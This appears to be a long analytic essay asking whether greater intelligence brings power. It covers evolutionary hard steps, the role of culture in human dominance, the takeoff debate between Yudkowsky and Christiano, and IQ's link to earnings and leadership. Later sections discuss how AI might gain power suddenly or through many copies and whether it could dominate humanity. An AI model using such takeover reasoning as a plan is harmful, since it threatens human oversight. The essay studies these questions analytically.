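Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time T, and a step has a much longer expected wait, τ. The chance that the step happens in time is about T/τ. If there are n such steps, the chance that all of them happen is about the product of these fractions. They must also happen in the right order, since animals cannot evolve before complex cells do. Events that fall at random times can come in n! different orders (for four events, 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24), and only one order will do. So the chance of success is

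P ≈ (T/τ₁) × (T/τ₂) × … × (T/τₙ) / n!

Suppose general intelligence requires four evolutionary steps in order, each with an expected wait of 50 billion years, on a planet that stays habitable for 5 billion. The habitable period is 0.1 of each expected wait, so the chance of completing all four steps in time is about 0.1⁴/24, or 4 in a million.

By the same formula, the chance of completing all n steps by time t grows in proportion to tⁿ. With four steps, a planet halfway through its habitable period has had only a sixteenth of its total chance of success, because (½)⁴ = 1/16. Most successes therefore come late. On planets that complete every step, the kth step comes on average k/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period, so the steps are evenly spaced on average and the last comes at n/(n + 1).

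We can therefore estimate n for Earth by dividing the time before humans arrived by the time left. If Earth became safe for life 3.9 billion years ago and will stay so for another billion, n is about four. Humans then arrived 3.9/4.9, or 80 per cent, of the way through the habitable period, which is where four hard steps would put them on average.

The estimate is rough because it comes from a single planet and depends on uncertain dates. Carter first thought there had been only one or two hard steps, because he assumed the Sun would leave Earth habitable for about another five billion years. He raised the number to five or six after seeing newer climate models. Other researchers have found that as many as twelve are statistically compatible with the evidence. But some models now predict that complex life has another 1.9 billion years, which would lower the estimate from four to two.

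The timing is even weaker evidence of how hard the steps were. If each of the four steps had an expected wait of 500 billion years instead of 50 billion, the chance of success would fall to about 4 in ten billion, but successful planets would still finish 80 per cent of the way through.

To illustrate this, Shulman and Bostrom quote Robin Hanson's comparison with a lock-picker who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks' expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and you hear only about the attempts that open all five in time. In those attempts, the two easy locks open quickly, but the three harder ones all take about the same time, typically 15 to 20 minutes. A lock with an expected time of a million years would look like the other hard ones, because any attempt in which it took longer has been left out.

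### Rare, or only late?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated how improbable the origins of life, complex (eukaryotic) cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence were, using the dates of these four transitions. They started from a prior, or belief held before seeing the data, that gave equal probability to every order of magnitude of waiting time. A wait of one to ten million years was as likely as a wait of one to ten trillion years. They then updated this prior with the dates, allowing for the fact that nobody would exist to observe a planet where the transitions came too late.

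"The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare" concludes that the expected waits for the evolutionary transitions that led to intelligent life probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. It also finds a substantial probability that fewer than one habitable planet in 10²⁴ produces intelligent life, in which case humans could well be alone in the observable universe.

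This conclusion about how rare intelligence is depends heavily on the prior, specifically on the longest wait the researchers allow. The later transitions took hundreds of millions of years or more, which counts against very short waits. But waits of a hundred billion years and a hundred trillion would look the same to the survivors, so the data can't rule out either.

One argument for very long waits is that a transition might require many particular changes at once. If it needs 100 features that can each take one of two forms, only one combination in about 10³⁰ will work. Human language, for example, might have depended on a set of mutations that were useless until they all came together. Others argue that natural selection improved language gradually, as it did the eye. Each change would then have helped to preserve the next, and the calculation would not apply.

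Mills and colleagues dispute the need for any hard steps. They take the five most popular candidates from earlier work: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between them is 0.84 billion years, and the longest gaps are only two to three times the shortest. This is roughly the even spacing that Carter's model predicts, but it is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because researchers have sometimes used even spacing to choose the steps. Carter himself assigned two hard steps to each of the two long eons of Earth's history and one to each of the short ones.

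Each of the five also seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking them improbable. Image-forming eyes, by contrast, evolved perhaps 40 times. But an event can look unique without being improbable:

- Other lineages may have made the same change and then died out. All land plants owe their photosynthesis to a cell that took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing separately about 100 million years ago, and only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have heard of them.
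- The first lineage to make the change may have occupied the available niche, leaving no room for a second.
- The change may have destroyed the conditions that made it possible. Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and photosynthesis later filled the air with it.

Low oxygen could also have delayed the arrival of humans. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88 per cent. Oxygen settled near its present level only 400 to 420 million years ago, so Earth has reliably had breathable air for the last 9 per cent of its history.

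If the clock for humans starts at the rise of oxygen, the estimate becomes 0.4 hard steps (0.4 billion years used divided by one billion left). Humans would then have arrived early in their window, so the timing gives no reason to think that anything after the rise of oxygen was especially improbable.

Carter had anticipated part of this objection. Living things produced the oxygen, so its rise could have been a hard step or the consequence of one. Mills and colleagues reply that in some models oxygen eventually reaches modern levels once the right kind of photosynthesis exists. They accept that if the rise was improbable, there would still be hard steps, though geological ones, and they don't claim to have refuted Carter.

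"A reassessment of the 'hard-steps' model for the evolution of intelligent life" (Mills et al., 2025) shows that the timing of human evolution alone doesn't establish Brandon Carter's conclusion that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve within a star's lifetime. The paper's alternative is that humans couldn't have evolved until Earth's atmosphere had enough oxygen. This leaves a smaller puzzle, because the speed at which a planet gains oxygen has no obvious connection to its star's lifetime either. Oxygenation could have taken fifty million years or fifty billion.

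Telescopes may eventually help decide between the two views. If the origin of life was a hard step, few Earth-like planets should have gases that living things produce. If life is common but oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is rare, many planets should have atmospheres like that of the early Earth, which had life but almost no oxygen. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich air and signs of technology should both be common on older Earth-like planets. Geologists could also find fossils of complex cells that arose separately from our ancestors, which would remove the origin of complex cells from the list of candidate hard steps.

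Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the hard-steps model to predict that planets around M dwarfs are uninhabitable. M dwarfs are small, dim stars that make up about three quarters of all stars and burn far longer than the Sun. With four hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has about 10,000 times the chance of producing intelligent life. If planets around M dwarfs were habitable, nearly all observers should therefore live on them, and it would be odd that we don't.

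Most of these observations would test the early steps. Finding oxygen on a hundred planets would suggest that photosynthesis evolves easily, but the step from clever animals to technology could still be very hard. Only signs of technology elsewhere would test that step directly. Astronomers have found none, but they have searched so little that this is weak evidence.

### What our own existence can show

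Intelligence could be very hard to evolve even though it evolved on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom explain why by comparing two possibilities. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In either case, every civilisation that evolved will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that what we can observe is limited by the conditions we needed in order to exist.

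Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. In one thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. According to the self-sampling assumption, each person should reason as if they were a random member of the group of observers they belong to. Before they see their room number, they should consider heads and tails equally likely. If they then learn that they are in one of the first ten rooms, they should consider heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1 per cent would be after tails.

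Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many observers exist, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads before you see the number. Seeing the number makes the two equally likely again.

The self-indication assumption favors hypotheses on which there are more observers like us, so it strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. It makes that view 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the view that intelligence is hard to evolve. No biological evidence could realistically overcome that ratio, and many people see this as a reason to distrust the assumption. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should become certain that we live in one.

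Under the self-sampling assumption, the mere fact that we evolved does not help us judge whether general intelligence was easy or hard to evolve. But evidence about traits that our existence did not require still counts. For example, humans would exist whether or not bats had evolved echolocation. Suppose echolocation appears either on 1 per cent of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding it here then multiplies the odds that it appears on all of them by 100.

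Convergent evolution helps us judge how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. We could not have existed unless our own ancestors had evolved good memories and the ability to learn, however improbable that was, but we would exist even if octopuses were as simple as clams. So if getting from a wormlike ancestor to flexible problem-solving required extraordinary luck, we should expect to see it only in our own line. Crows, elephants and octopuses also solve problems flexibly, which shows that it didn't require such luck.

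This repairs only part of the argument. All these animals inherited neurons from ancestors they share with us, and evolving neurons may have taken extraordinary luck. They might also have inherited some less visible advantage. Eyes, for example, seem to have evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. The brain of a crow or an octopus also might never be able to develop into something like ours, just as a program that plays superb chess cannot easily be adapted to other work. And none of these animals shows how hard it was to get from their abilities to ours.

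Shulman and Bostrom apply the hard-steps model to the period since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated, about six million years ago. That period is very short compared with the billions of years over which hard steps should be spread. If there were four hard steps and the last was the arrival of humans, the chance that any of the other three fell within those six million years is only about 1 in 200. They infer that at most one hard step has occurred since the split.

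*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) later weakened this inference by adding disasters that can undo a step, such as the extinction of the only lineage to have made it. A planet then produces intelligence only if the next steps come before the next disaster, so where intelligence does evolve, the hard steps can be close together. If complex life is more vulnerable to disasters than simple life, the steps cluster towards the present. In any case, a single hard step would be enough to make human-level intelligence extremely rare.

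### Does easy to evolve mean easy to build?

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if a blind process like evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that the argument from evolution needs a further premise, that whatever is not too hard for evolution is not too hard for engineers. Support for that premise has to come from evidence about engineers rather than from the history of life, and someone with enough confidence in engineers would not need the argument from evolution.

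One way round the problem would be to make computers repeat what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take by counting neurons. They put the total in the world's insects at about 10²⁴ and multiplied it by ten to allow for other animals. Simulating those 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution, and finishing within a year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote could do 10¹⁶.

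Engineers could develop general intelligence with less computation than replicating evolution would take, because evolution did not select only for intelligence. Brains use a lot of energy and slow an animal's growth, so natural selection often favours simpler ones. Much of selection also acts on other traits, such as those involved in the continuing contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

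The same differences mean that intelligence could be hard to evolve but much easier to build. The first four of the five commonly proposed hard steps are the origins of life, photosynthesis, complex cells and animal bodies. An engineer with electricity and computer chips doesn't need to repeat any of them. Even if the chance of intelligence evolving on a planet like Earth is 4 in a million or lower, most of that improbability may come from steps that engineers can skip.

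The developers of today's leading AI models trained neural networks largely on what people had already written, rather than rerunning evolution, so they began with products of human intelligence that evolution never had. The cost of this approach depends on chips, data and researchers, and could be low enough for many companies to afford even if no other planet in the galaxy ever produces a technological species.

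## Did intelligence or culture make humans dominant?

People took thousands of generations to build up the knowledge that AI developers now use as training data. Some anthropologists think this knowledge, more than individual brainpower, let humans take over the Earth. If so, the comparison between humans and gorillas does not quite support the conclusion Bostrom drew from it.

Being smarter does not usually let one animal control another. Chimpanzees are smarter than leopards, but leopards kill chimpanzees. In the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, the original poster knew of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the others. This leaves open why intelligence helped humans so much more.

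### The cognitive niche

In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that humans succeeded by reasoning and working together. Apart from fruit, almost everything animals eat comes from living things that have evolved defences. Antelopes run, armadillos burrow and plants make poisons. Other animals take many generations to evolve ways around these defences, but humans can devise them in an afternoon, too fast for the plants and animals they eat to evolve a response. Pinker notes that prehistoric humans probably drove many large animals extinct when they first entered new regions.

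One of his examples is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. They recognise an occupied burrow by the insects at its entrance, fill it with smoke from burning termite nests, and seal the other exits where smoke comes out. On one hunt, after the hunters had dug several holes without finding the animal, a man knotted the end of a vine and twirled it down the burrow. His companions listened through the ground for the knot, dug where they heard it, and found the armadillo at once. The hunters had inherited some of these techniques and improvised others.

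Pinker thinks humans became dominant by combining reasoning with grammatical language and cooperation between people who are not related. Each of the three makes the others more valuable. If I teach you to fish, for example, I still know how to do it myself. Knowledge is therefore ideal for trading favours, because the giver loses little by sharing it and the recipient gains a lot.

### The cultural niche

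In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee. But they think no human is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat.

"The Cultural Niche" describes what a person marooned in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, would need to survive. They would need clothes made of caribou skin, taken in autumn when the fur is the right thickness, and sewn with needles that make holes narrower than the thread. They would have to build a snow house that stays warm without melting, and carve a stone lamp that burns seal fat through a moss wick. To eat, they would have to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow and wait beside it in the dark with a harpoon whose head comes off in the animal. The local Inuit knew how to do all this because they had learned it from other people.

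On this view, useful knowledge can build up without anyone understanding it. A young hunter sees that his uncle's bow shoots further than his own, and copies its thickness, taper and the way the sinew is plaited. The plaiting may be all that matters, but the copy still works. In Fiji, taboos keep pregnant women from eating the fish most likely to carry dangerous toxins. The women all observe the same taboos but give different reasons for them.

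Pinker also believes that people build on one another's discoveries, but he thinks evolutionary theory doesn't need to give culture a special role. Boyd and colleagues reply that copying does not automatically make a population better off. Suppose that working out how to hunt seals brings in food worth 10 units and takes effort worth 4, a net gain of 6. The first imitator gets the 10 without the effort, so imitation spreads. But as imitators increasingly copy other imitators, more of what they copy is out of date, and their average gain falls. It settles at 6, because below that people do better by working things out themselves. The whole population then averages 6, as it would if nobody copied anyone.

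Copying raises that average only if it also improves what people know. It can do this if people copy what is hard to discover and work out the easy things themselves, if each generation makes small changes to a good design, or if learners compare several teachers and combine the best of each. Boyd and colleagues think humans do all three and other animals barely do them.

### Stranded explorers and lost tools

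Two Arctic expeditions provide a rough test of whether intelligence or culture matters more. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two well-equipped ships into the Arctic with food for three years. Ice trapped them at King William Island, and every man died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and the Inuit name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dogs, and his crew survived.

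Franklin's men had the same kind of brains as the Netsilik and about two years to use them. The comparison is imperfect because there were over a hundred men, while the Netsilik lived in much smaller groups, and lead from the expedition's tinned food may have weakened the men. But the case shows well enough that intelligence is not sufficient. Intelligence still matters, since Amundsen needed a human brain to learn from the Netsilik. A chimpanzee that spent those winters with the same teachers would not have learned to build a snow house.

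The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test, because they were experienced Arctic hunters in their own territory. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, whose possessions were buried with them. The survivors no longer had kayaks, bows or three-pronged fishing spears. They remembered these things but couldn't work out how to make them, and their numbers fell. About 40 years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how.

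In 2004 Henrich proposed a model of how a small group can lose skills like these. Everyone tries to copy the group's most skilled member. The most likely result falls short of the original by an amount α, but results vary (the size of this variation is β), and occasionally a pupil does better than the teacher. The more people try, the better the best attempt is likely to be. From one generation to the next, the group's average skill changes by

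−α + β(0.58 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. The skill improves only if N is greater than e raised to the power (α/β − 0.58). If α is seven times β, that takes about 600 people. If the skill is slightly harder to copy, so that α is eight times β, it takes about 1,700. A shrinking group should therefore lose its most difficult skills first.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested whether larger populations use more kinds of tools by counting those used for fishing and gathering shellfish in ten Pacific island societies. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71. But the relationship is loose, since Yap, with fewer than 5,000 people, had 43 kinds of tool, and the Trobriand Islands, with about 8,000, had 19. Other researchers, including Mark Collard, have found that among hunter-gatherers a harsh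 environment predicts complex tools better than population size does.

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, call a community that pools its knowledge a collective brain, and cite more recent evidence that its size matters. In the United States between 1880 and 1940, counties with more people produced more patents per person, and the effect was stronger where the population was more diverse. Inventive people may have moved to such places, so the researchers tried to rule this out using accidents of history, such as where railways ran when a famine abroad sent immigrants to America.

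Population size probably affects how much a society knows, though there is no reliable estimate of how strong the effect is. The stories of Franklin and the Polar Inuit are stronger evidence for the cultural view because they don't depend on that effect.

### Toddlers and apes

If humans were simply more intelligent than apes, they should outperform apes on every kind of problem. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007), using 32 orangutans and the toddlers and chimpanzees in whom researchers found no general factor.

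On problems about space, quantity and causes, the children and the chimpanzees were each right about 68 per cent of the time, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On problems that involved learning from others, communicating or working out what someone intended, the children scored about 74 per cent and the apes 33 to 36 per cent. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes one social task in which an experimenter showed how to get food out of a tube. The children copied the experimenter, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

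Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans start with a special talent for learning from others, and that their other abilities grow out of it. The result fits that account well, but there are two reasons for caution. The experimenters were human, so the children were learning from their own species and the apes were not. Human brains also mature slowly, so a toddler who matches a chimpanzee on tests of causes and quantities will outscore it by age twenty. Years of teaching may explain that gap, but it would also appear if human brains developed better reasoning as they matured, whatever they were taught.

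Experiments with puzzle boxes separate copying from reasoning more clearly. An adult opens a box to get a reward and includes some steps that are plainly useless. Children copy every step, whereas chimpanzees mostly leave out the useless ones and so open the box more efficiently. The children's habit makes sense when people rely on many techniques that nobody fully understands, because an apparently pointless step in preparing a poisonous root may be the one that makes it safe to eat.

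### Can other animals accumulate culture?

In 2011 Boyd and colleagues could find no convincing case of animals learning something from each other that none of them could have learned alone. Two experiments published in 2024 provided examples.

Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and others built a box that a bumblebee could open only by pushing one tab aside and then another. The first push earned no reward. Bees left alone with the box never opened it, and the experimenters could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first push. But about a third of the untrained bees that watched a demonstrator learned both pushes without ever being rewarded for the first.

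Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 in all, a machine that dispensed peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold open a drawer, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None managed it in three months. After the researchers taught one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned the technique.

These experiments refute the idea that only humans can learn what they could not have invented. But in both cases people supplied the invention. Human culture accumulates because people improve on what they learn and pass on the improvements, which neither the bees nor the chimpanzees did. *The origins of human cumulative culture* treats this difference as one of degree, since researchers have found some form of teaching and most other supposedly unique human abilities in other species.

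A difference of degree can still have large effects. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 per cent it passes through about 20, and at 99 per cent about 100. A species that copies slightly better could therefore keep and build on far more of what its members discover.

### Brains and culture grew together

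The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Henrich and Muthukrishna say that our ancestors' brains gained 56 billion neurons over about two million years, and they think natural selection favoured these neurons mainly for learning from others. Large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, so they evolve only if their benefits outweigh these drawbacks. The more useful knowledge a group has, the more an individual gains from being able to learn it. Better learners then add to the group's knowledge, which makes even bigger brains worthwhile.

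Culture might also make individual intelligence less valuable, because an animal that can copy its neighbours has less need to solve problems itself. *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* (2017) calls this a paradox and asks for a clearer account of when culture should favour intelligence and when it should substitute for it. One possible answer is that simple skills are easy to copy without thinking, while complicated ones take intelligence even to copy.

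In both views, humans have unusual intelligence, language, cooperation and culture, and these evolved together. The views differ on whether people who use a technique usually understand why it works, and on whether a clever species would automatically accumulate culture. On the first point, the evidence favours Boyd and colleagues, at least for old and complicated techniques such as those of the Inuit. The second is harder to judge because only one species has accumulated culture on a large scale.

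We can also compare cases where mainly culture or mainly intelligence differs. People a hundred thousand years ago had brains about as big as ours, but no farms, cities or writing. Almost all the growth in human power since then has come without any comparable change in the brain. On the other hand, chimpanzees raised in human homes, surrounded by human culture, did not learn to talk.

General intelligence was therefore necessary for human dominance but not sufficient, so the second of the five claims, that general intelligence gave humans power over other species, is only partly true. A lone human genius with no culture would have had little power over a gorilla, and the gorilla might well have had power over the human.

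### Would AI repeat the jump?

The dispute matters for AI because the human lineage gained so much power so fast. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree about what this implies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, thinks chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of humans' brain technology but nowhere near 10 per cent of humans' effect on the world. He argues that natural selection didn't have time to add very many genes, yet brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people could also build nuclear power stations. He infers that a small change in the design of a mind can suddenly make it good at a vast range of things, and that AI developers might stumble on such a change too.

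Christiano had already replied to this argument in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution selected for surviving offspring rather than usefulness. Evolution could not anticipate how valuable culture would become, and an individual gains little from passing on knowledge, even if the group gains a lot. A trait can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for it. AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful and will pay for each improvement, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. He expects someone to build a slightly worse but already very valuable AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one.

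Yudkowsky objects that this explains away the jump without showing that it can't happen again. Whatever evolution was selecting for, the human brain shows that a design can generalise far more widely than a chimpanzee's. A small improvement in a design can also have a large effect. Whether a nuclear chain reaction grows or shrinks depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. If that number is 0.999, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size after 10,000 rounds, whereas if it is 1.001, the reaction grows to about 22,000 times its original size.

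Christiano expected coding assistants to become steadily more useful and greatly speed up programming before AI became powerful enough to end the world. This is roughly what has happened. In 2021 he thought even the best assistants were not yet useful, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. This counts only slightly against Yudkowsky, who had said he would not be very surprised if the assistants stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. But it does show that AI can become very valuable without first making the kind of sudden jump he describes.

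### Ngo's two questions

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo divides Christiano's argument into two claims, both of which must be true for it to work. The first is that a few simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. The second is that AI developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more powerful. Ngo gave the first claim a 50 per cent chance of being true and the second 30 per cent. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 15 per cent, but Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden jump because he wasn't sure these were the right questions.

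Christiano thinks evolution missed an easy opportunity to produce a technological chimpanzee, and he may be right. But culture may instead be of little use until a species can copy accurately and live in large groups. In that case, even a breeder trying to produce such a chimpanzee would see little progress for a long time and then a lot at once. AI might progress the same way if some ability became useful only after several others were in place.

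He is unsure about the second question because people overlook things too. AI researchers largely neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. If a good idea goes unnoticed while computers get faster, discovering it late could have a much bigger effect than discovering it early would have had. Developers also train AI on what they can easily measure, which may not be what they want, so abilities they never aimed for could appear abruptly, as they did in humans.

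Ngo is right that wanting a useful AI does not guarantee a smooth path to one, but his comparison with evolution understates an advantage developers have. They can test each new model on the work they want done and keep whatever helps, without having to foresee which change will matter. Chimpanzees were not selected for how well they did that kind of work.

### If culture was the key

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the analogy for a different reason. Before humans had much culture, almost everything an animal learned died with it. Once people could pass on what they had learned, knowledge accumulated thousands of times faster than genes could change. Pope thinks this explains the sudden rise in human abilities, and that AI can't repeat it because developers already train models on what many generations of people learned.

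This inheritance explains some of the speed of recent progress. One participant in the discussion of chimpanzees and leopards suggested that somebody in 1950 with today's training methods and enough computing power might still not have got much out of a language model, because there was no internet to train it on. An AI can catch up with human knowledge by reading what people took thousands of years to learn, but it can do that only once. After that, new knowledge has to come from reasoning and experiments, and some experiments are slow however clever the experimenter is.

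The cultural view therefore weakens the fear that a machine somewhat more intelligent than any person would dominate humanity as humans dominate gorillas. Humanity, unlike gorillas, has libraries, laboratories and billions of people. Such a machine would be more like a brilliant new colleague. If it were cut off from everyone else's knowledge and equipment, it might fail as Franklin's expedition did in the Arctic.

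But the same view makes large numbers of AIs look more formidable. A human expert takes 20 or 30 years to train and eventually dies, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI in minutes. In Henrich's model, α measures how far a pupil usually falls short of the teacher. For an exact copy of an AI, α is zero, so a population of any size can preserve a skill. If developers also find efficient ways to give every copy what one copy has learned, a million AIs could accumulate knowledge faster than any human society.

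A million copies are not as good as a million different minds, however, because Henrich's calculation depends on learners varying, and identical models will tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Henrich and Muthukrishna add that groups can share too much. When everyone quickly adopts the best existing solution, nobody develops an alternative that starts out worse but could end up better. They think this happened to electric cars, which were over a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 and then largely disappeared after Ford's Model T came out in 1908. Developers could counter both problems by training different models and letting them work separately for a while, but they would have to do so deliberately.

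If Yudkowsky is right about how humans came to dominate, an AI producer could gain a great deal, perhaps suddenly, from a single improvement in design. If Boyd and Henrich are right, it would need far more than one clever design, because power would come from running many AIs, connecting them well and giving them the means to experiment. Competitors can also use much of recorded human knowledge, so the producer's advantage would depend on its AIs making new discoveries that it can keep to itself.

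## Do the most intelligent people hold the most power?

Some eight billion people already have general intelligence, and most of them have little power over anyone else. Only the upper end of the human range is scarce, and even that includes many people. About 2 per cent of people score above 130 on an IQ test, which would be more than 160 million people if the rate held worldwide. If unusual intelligence were enough to give someone power, we would expect such people to run most companies and governments.

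### What an IQ score measures

An IQ test produces a raw score, such as the number of correct answers. Testers compare it with the scores of a large sample of people, then convert the person's position into a number on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone with an IQ of 115 scores higher than about 84 per cent of people, and someone with an IQ of 130 scores higher than about 98 per cent. If everyone became twice as good at reasoning, testers would rescale the test and the average would still be 100.

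Like g, an IQ therefore only ranks people, without showing how far apart they are. The standard deviation of height among Swedish men is about 6.5 centimetres, so a man taller than 98 per cent of them is only about 7 per cent taller than average, whereas someone richer than 98 per cent of people may have many times the average wealth. IQ scores would look the same whether intelligence was spread out like height or like wealth.

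Some psychologists think IQ scores carry a little more information than a rank. RIOT IQ (2025), a company that sells an intelligence test, argues that the difference in intelligence between IQs of 80 and 90 is the same as between 110 and 120. Critics reply that nobody has shown this, because the even spacing comes from the way testers convert raw scores into IQs. Both sides agree that a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

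Giving a vastly superhuman machine an IQ also makes little sense, because IQ measures rank among people. The top scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, which is as high as the ranking goes.

### Earnings and wealth

People with higher intelligence test scores tend to earn more. Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, reports a correlation of 0.20 between intelligence and income, from 31 studies of 58,758 people. Intelligence therefore accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in income (0.20 squared). Parental income predicts a person's income equally well. Intelligence correlates more strongly with occupational status (0.43) and education (0.56). Strenze also collects other researchers' meta-analyses, which found correlations of 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group and only 0.07 with success in negotiations.

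A weak correlation between cognitive skill and earnings can still mean a fair difference in pay. *Skills and Earnings* (Woessmann, 2024) reviews studies that tested young people and followed them into work. Most found that earnings were 10 to 20 per cent higher for each standard deviation of cognitive skill. Among adults in 32 countries, the figure for mathematical skill averages 20 per cent, and ranges from 10.7 per cent in Greece to 45.5 per cent in Singapore. A meta-analysis of low- and middle-income countries, *Educational and economic returns to cognitive ability*, gives only 4.5 per cent.

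If earnings rise by 20 per cent with each standard deviation of IQ, someone with an IQ of 145, which about one person in 740 has, would earn 1.2³, or about 1.7, times as much as an average person. That income would not buy much influence over a country.

The link with wealth is weaker still. *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) found that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year among Americans in their forties. But the same survey of 7,403 people showed no strong relationship between IQ and total wealth, according to Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007). The wealth analysis compared people in similar circumstances, so it may leave out wealth that intelligence brings indirectly, for example through a better education.

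Researchers disagree about whether cognitive ability keeps rising with wages among the highest earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

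Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found no such plateau in Finland or Norway, using data on over 350,000 men in each country. Their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports that ability rises most steeply among the highest earners. In an earlier note on the Finnish data, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Terviö could not explain why Sweden looked different.

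The dispute is more about the shape of the curve relating test scores to earnings than about its height. In all three countries, the average man in the top 1 per cent of earners was clever but not exceptional, scoring very roughly one standard deviation above ordinary earners. Almost no top earners in Finland and Norway had very low scores, while some men with high scores earned very little.

### Executives and politicians

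Earnings are only a rough guide to power, so studies of leaders are more useful. The best come from Sweden, where the military tested the intelligence of nearly all men at about 18, long before any of them led a company or a town.

In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied data on 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The men had taken tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, and psychologists had interviewed them and scored them on qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

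The typical chief executive of a large company, with more than about $1.3 billion in assets, scored higher than 83 per cent of men on the cognitive tests and 92 per cent in the interview, and earned more than 99.9 per cent of them. Fewer than a fifth of these executives were in the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability.

Intelligence improved a man's chances of becoming chief executive of a large company. About 17 per cent of these executives came from the top 4 per cent of scorers, so a man in that group was roughly four times as likely as the average man to become one. They were paid about 12 times as much as the general population, but Adams and colleagues attribute only about a tenth of this premium to cognitive ability, interview score and height combined.

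*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compared the intelligence test scores of Swedish politicians with those of the population, using records of about 50,000 people elected to local councils or parliament. Test scores were available only for men. Mayors averaged 0.68 standard deviations above the population mean, and members of parliament 0.84. Doctors, lawyers and academic social scientists scored higher on average than mayors.

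| Group of men | Typical percentile for cognitive ability | Equivalent IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish mayors | 75th | 110 |
| Swedish members of parliament | 80th | 113 |
| Top 1% of earners in Finland | 80th | 113 |
| Chief executives of large Swedish companies | 83rd | 114 |

The politicians also scored higher than their own brothers, and this gap was 70 per cent as large as their lead over the general population. Family advantages therefore do not explain most of that lead. Intelligence seems to help people into office in Sweden, at least up to a point.

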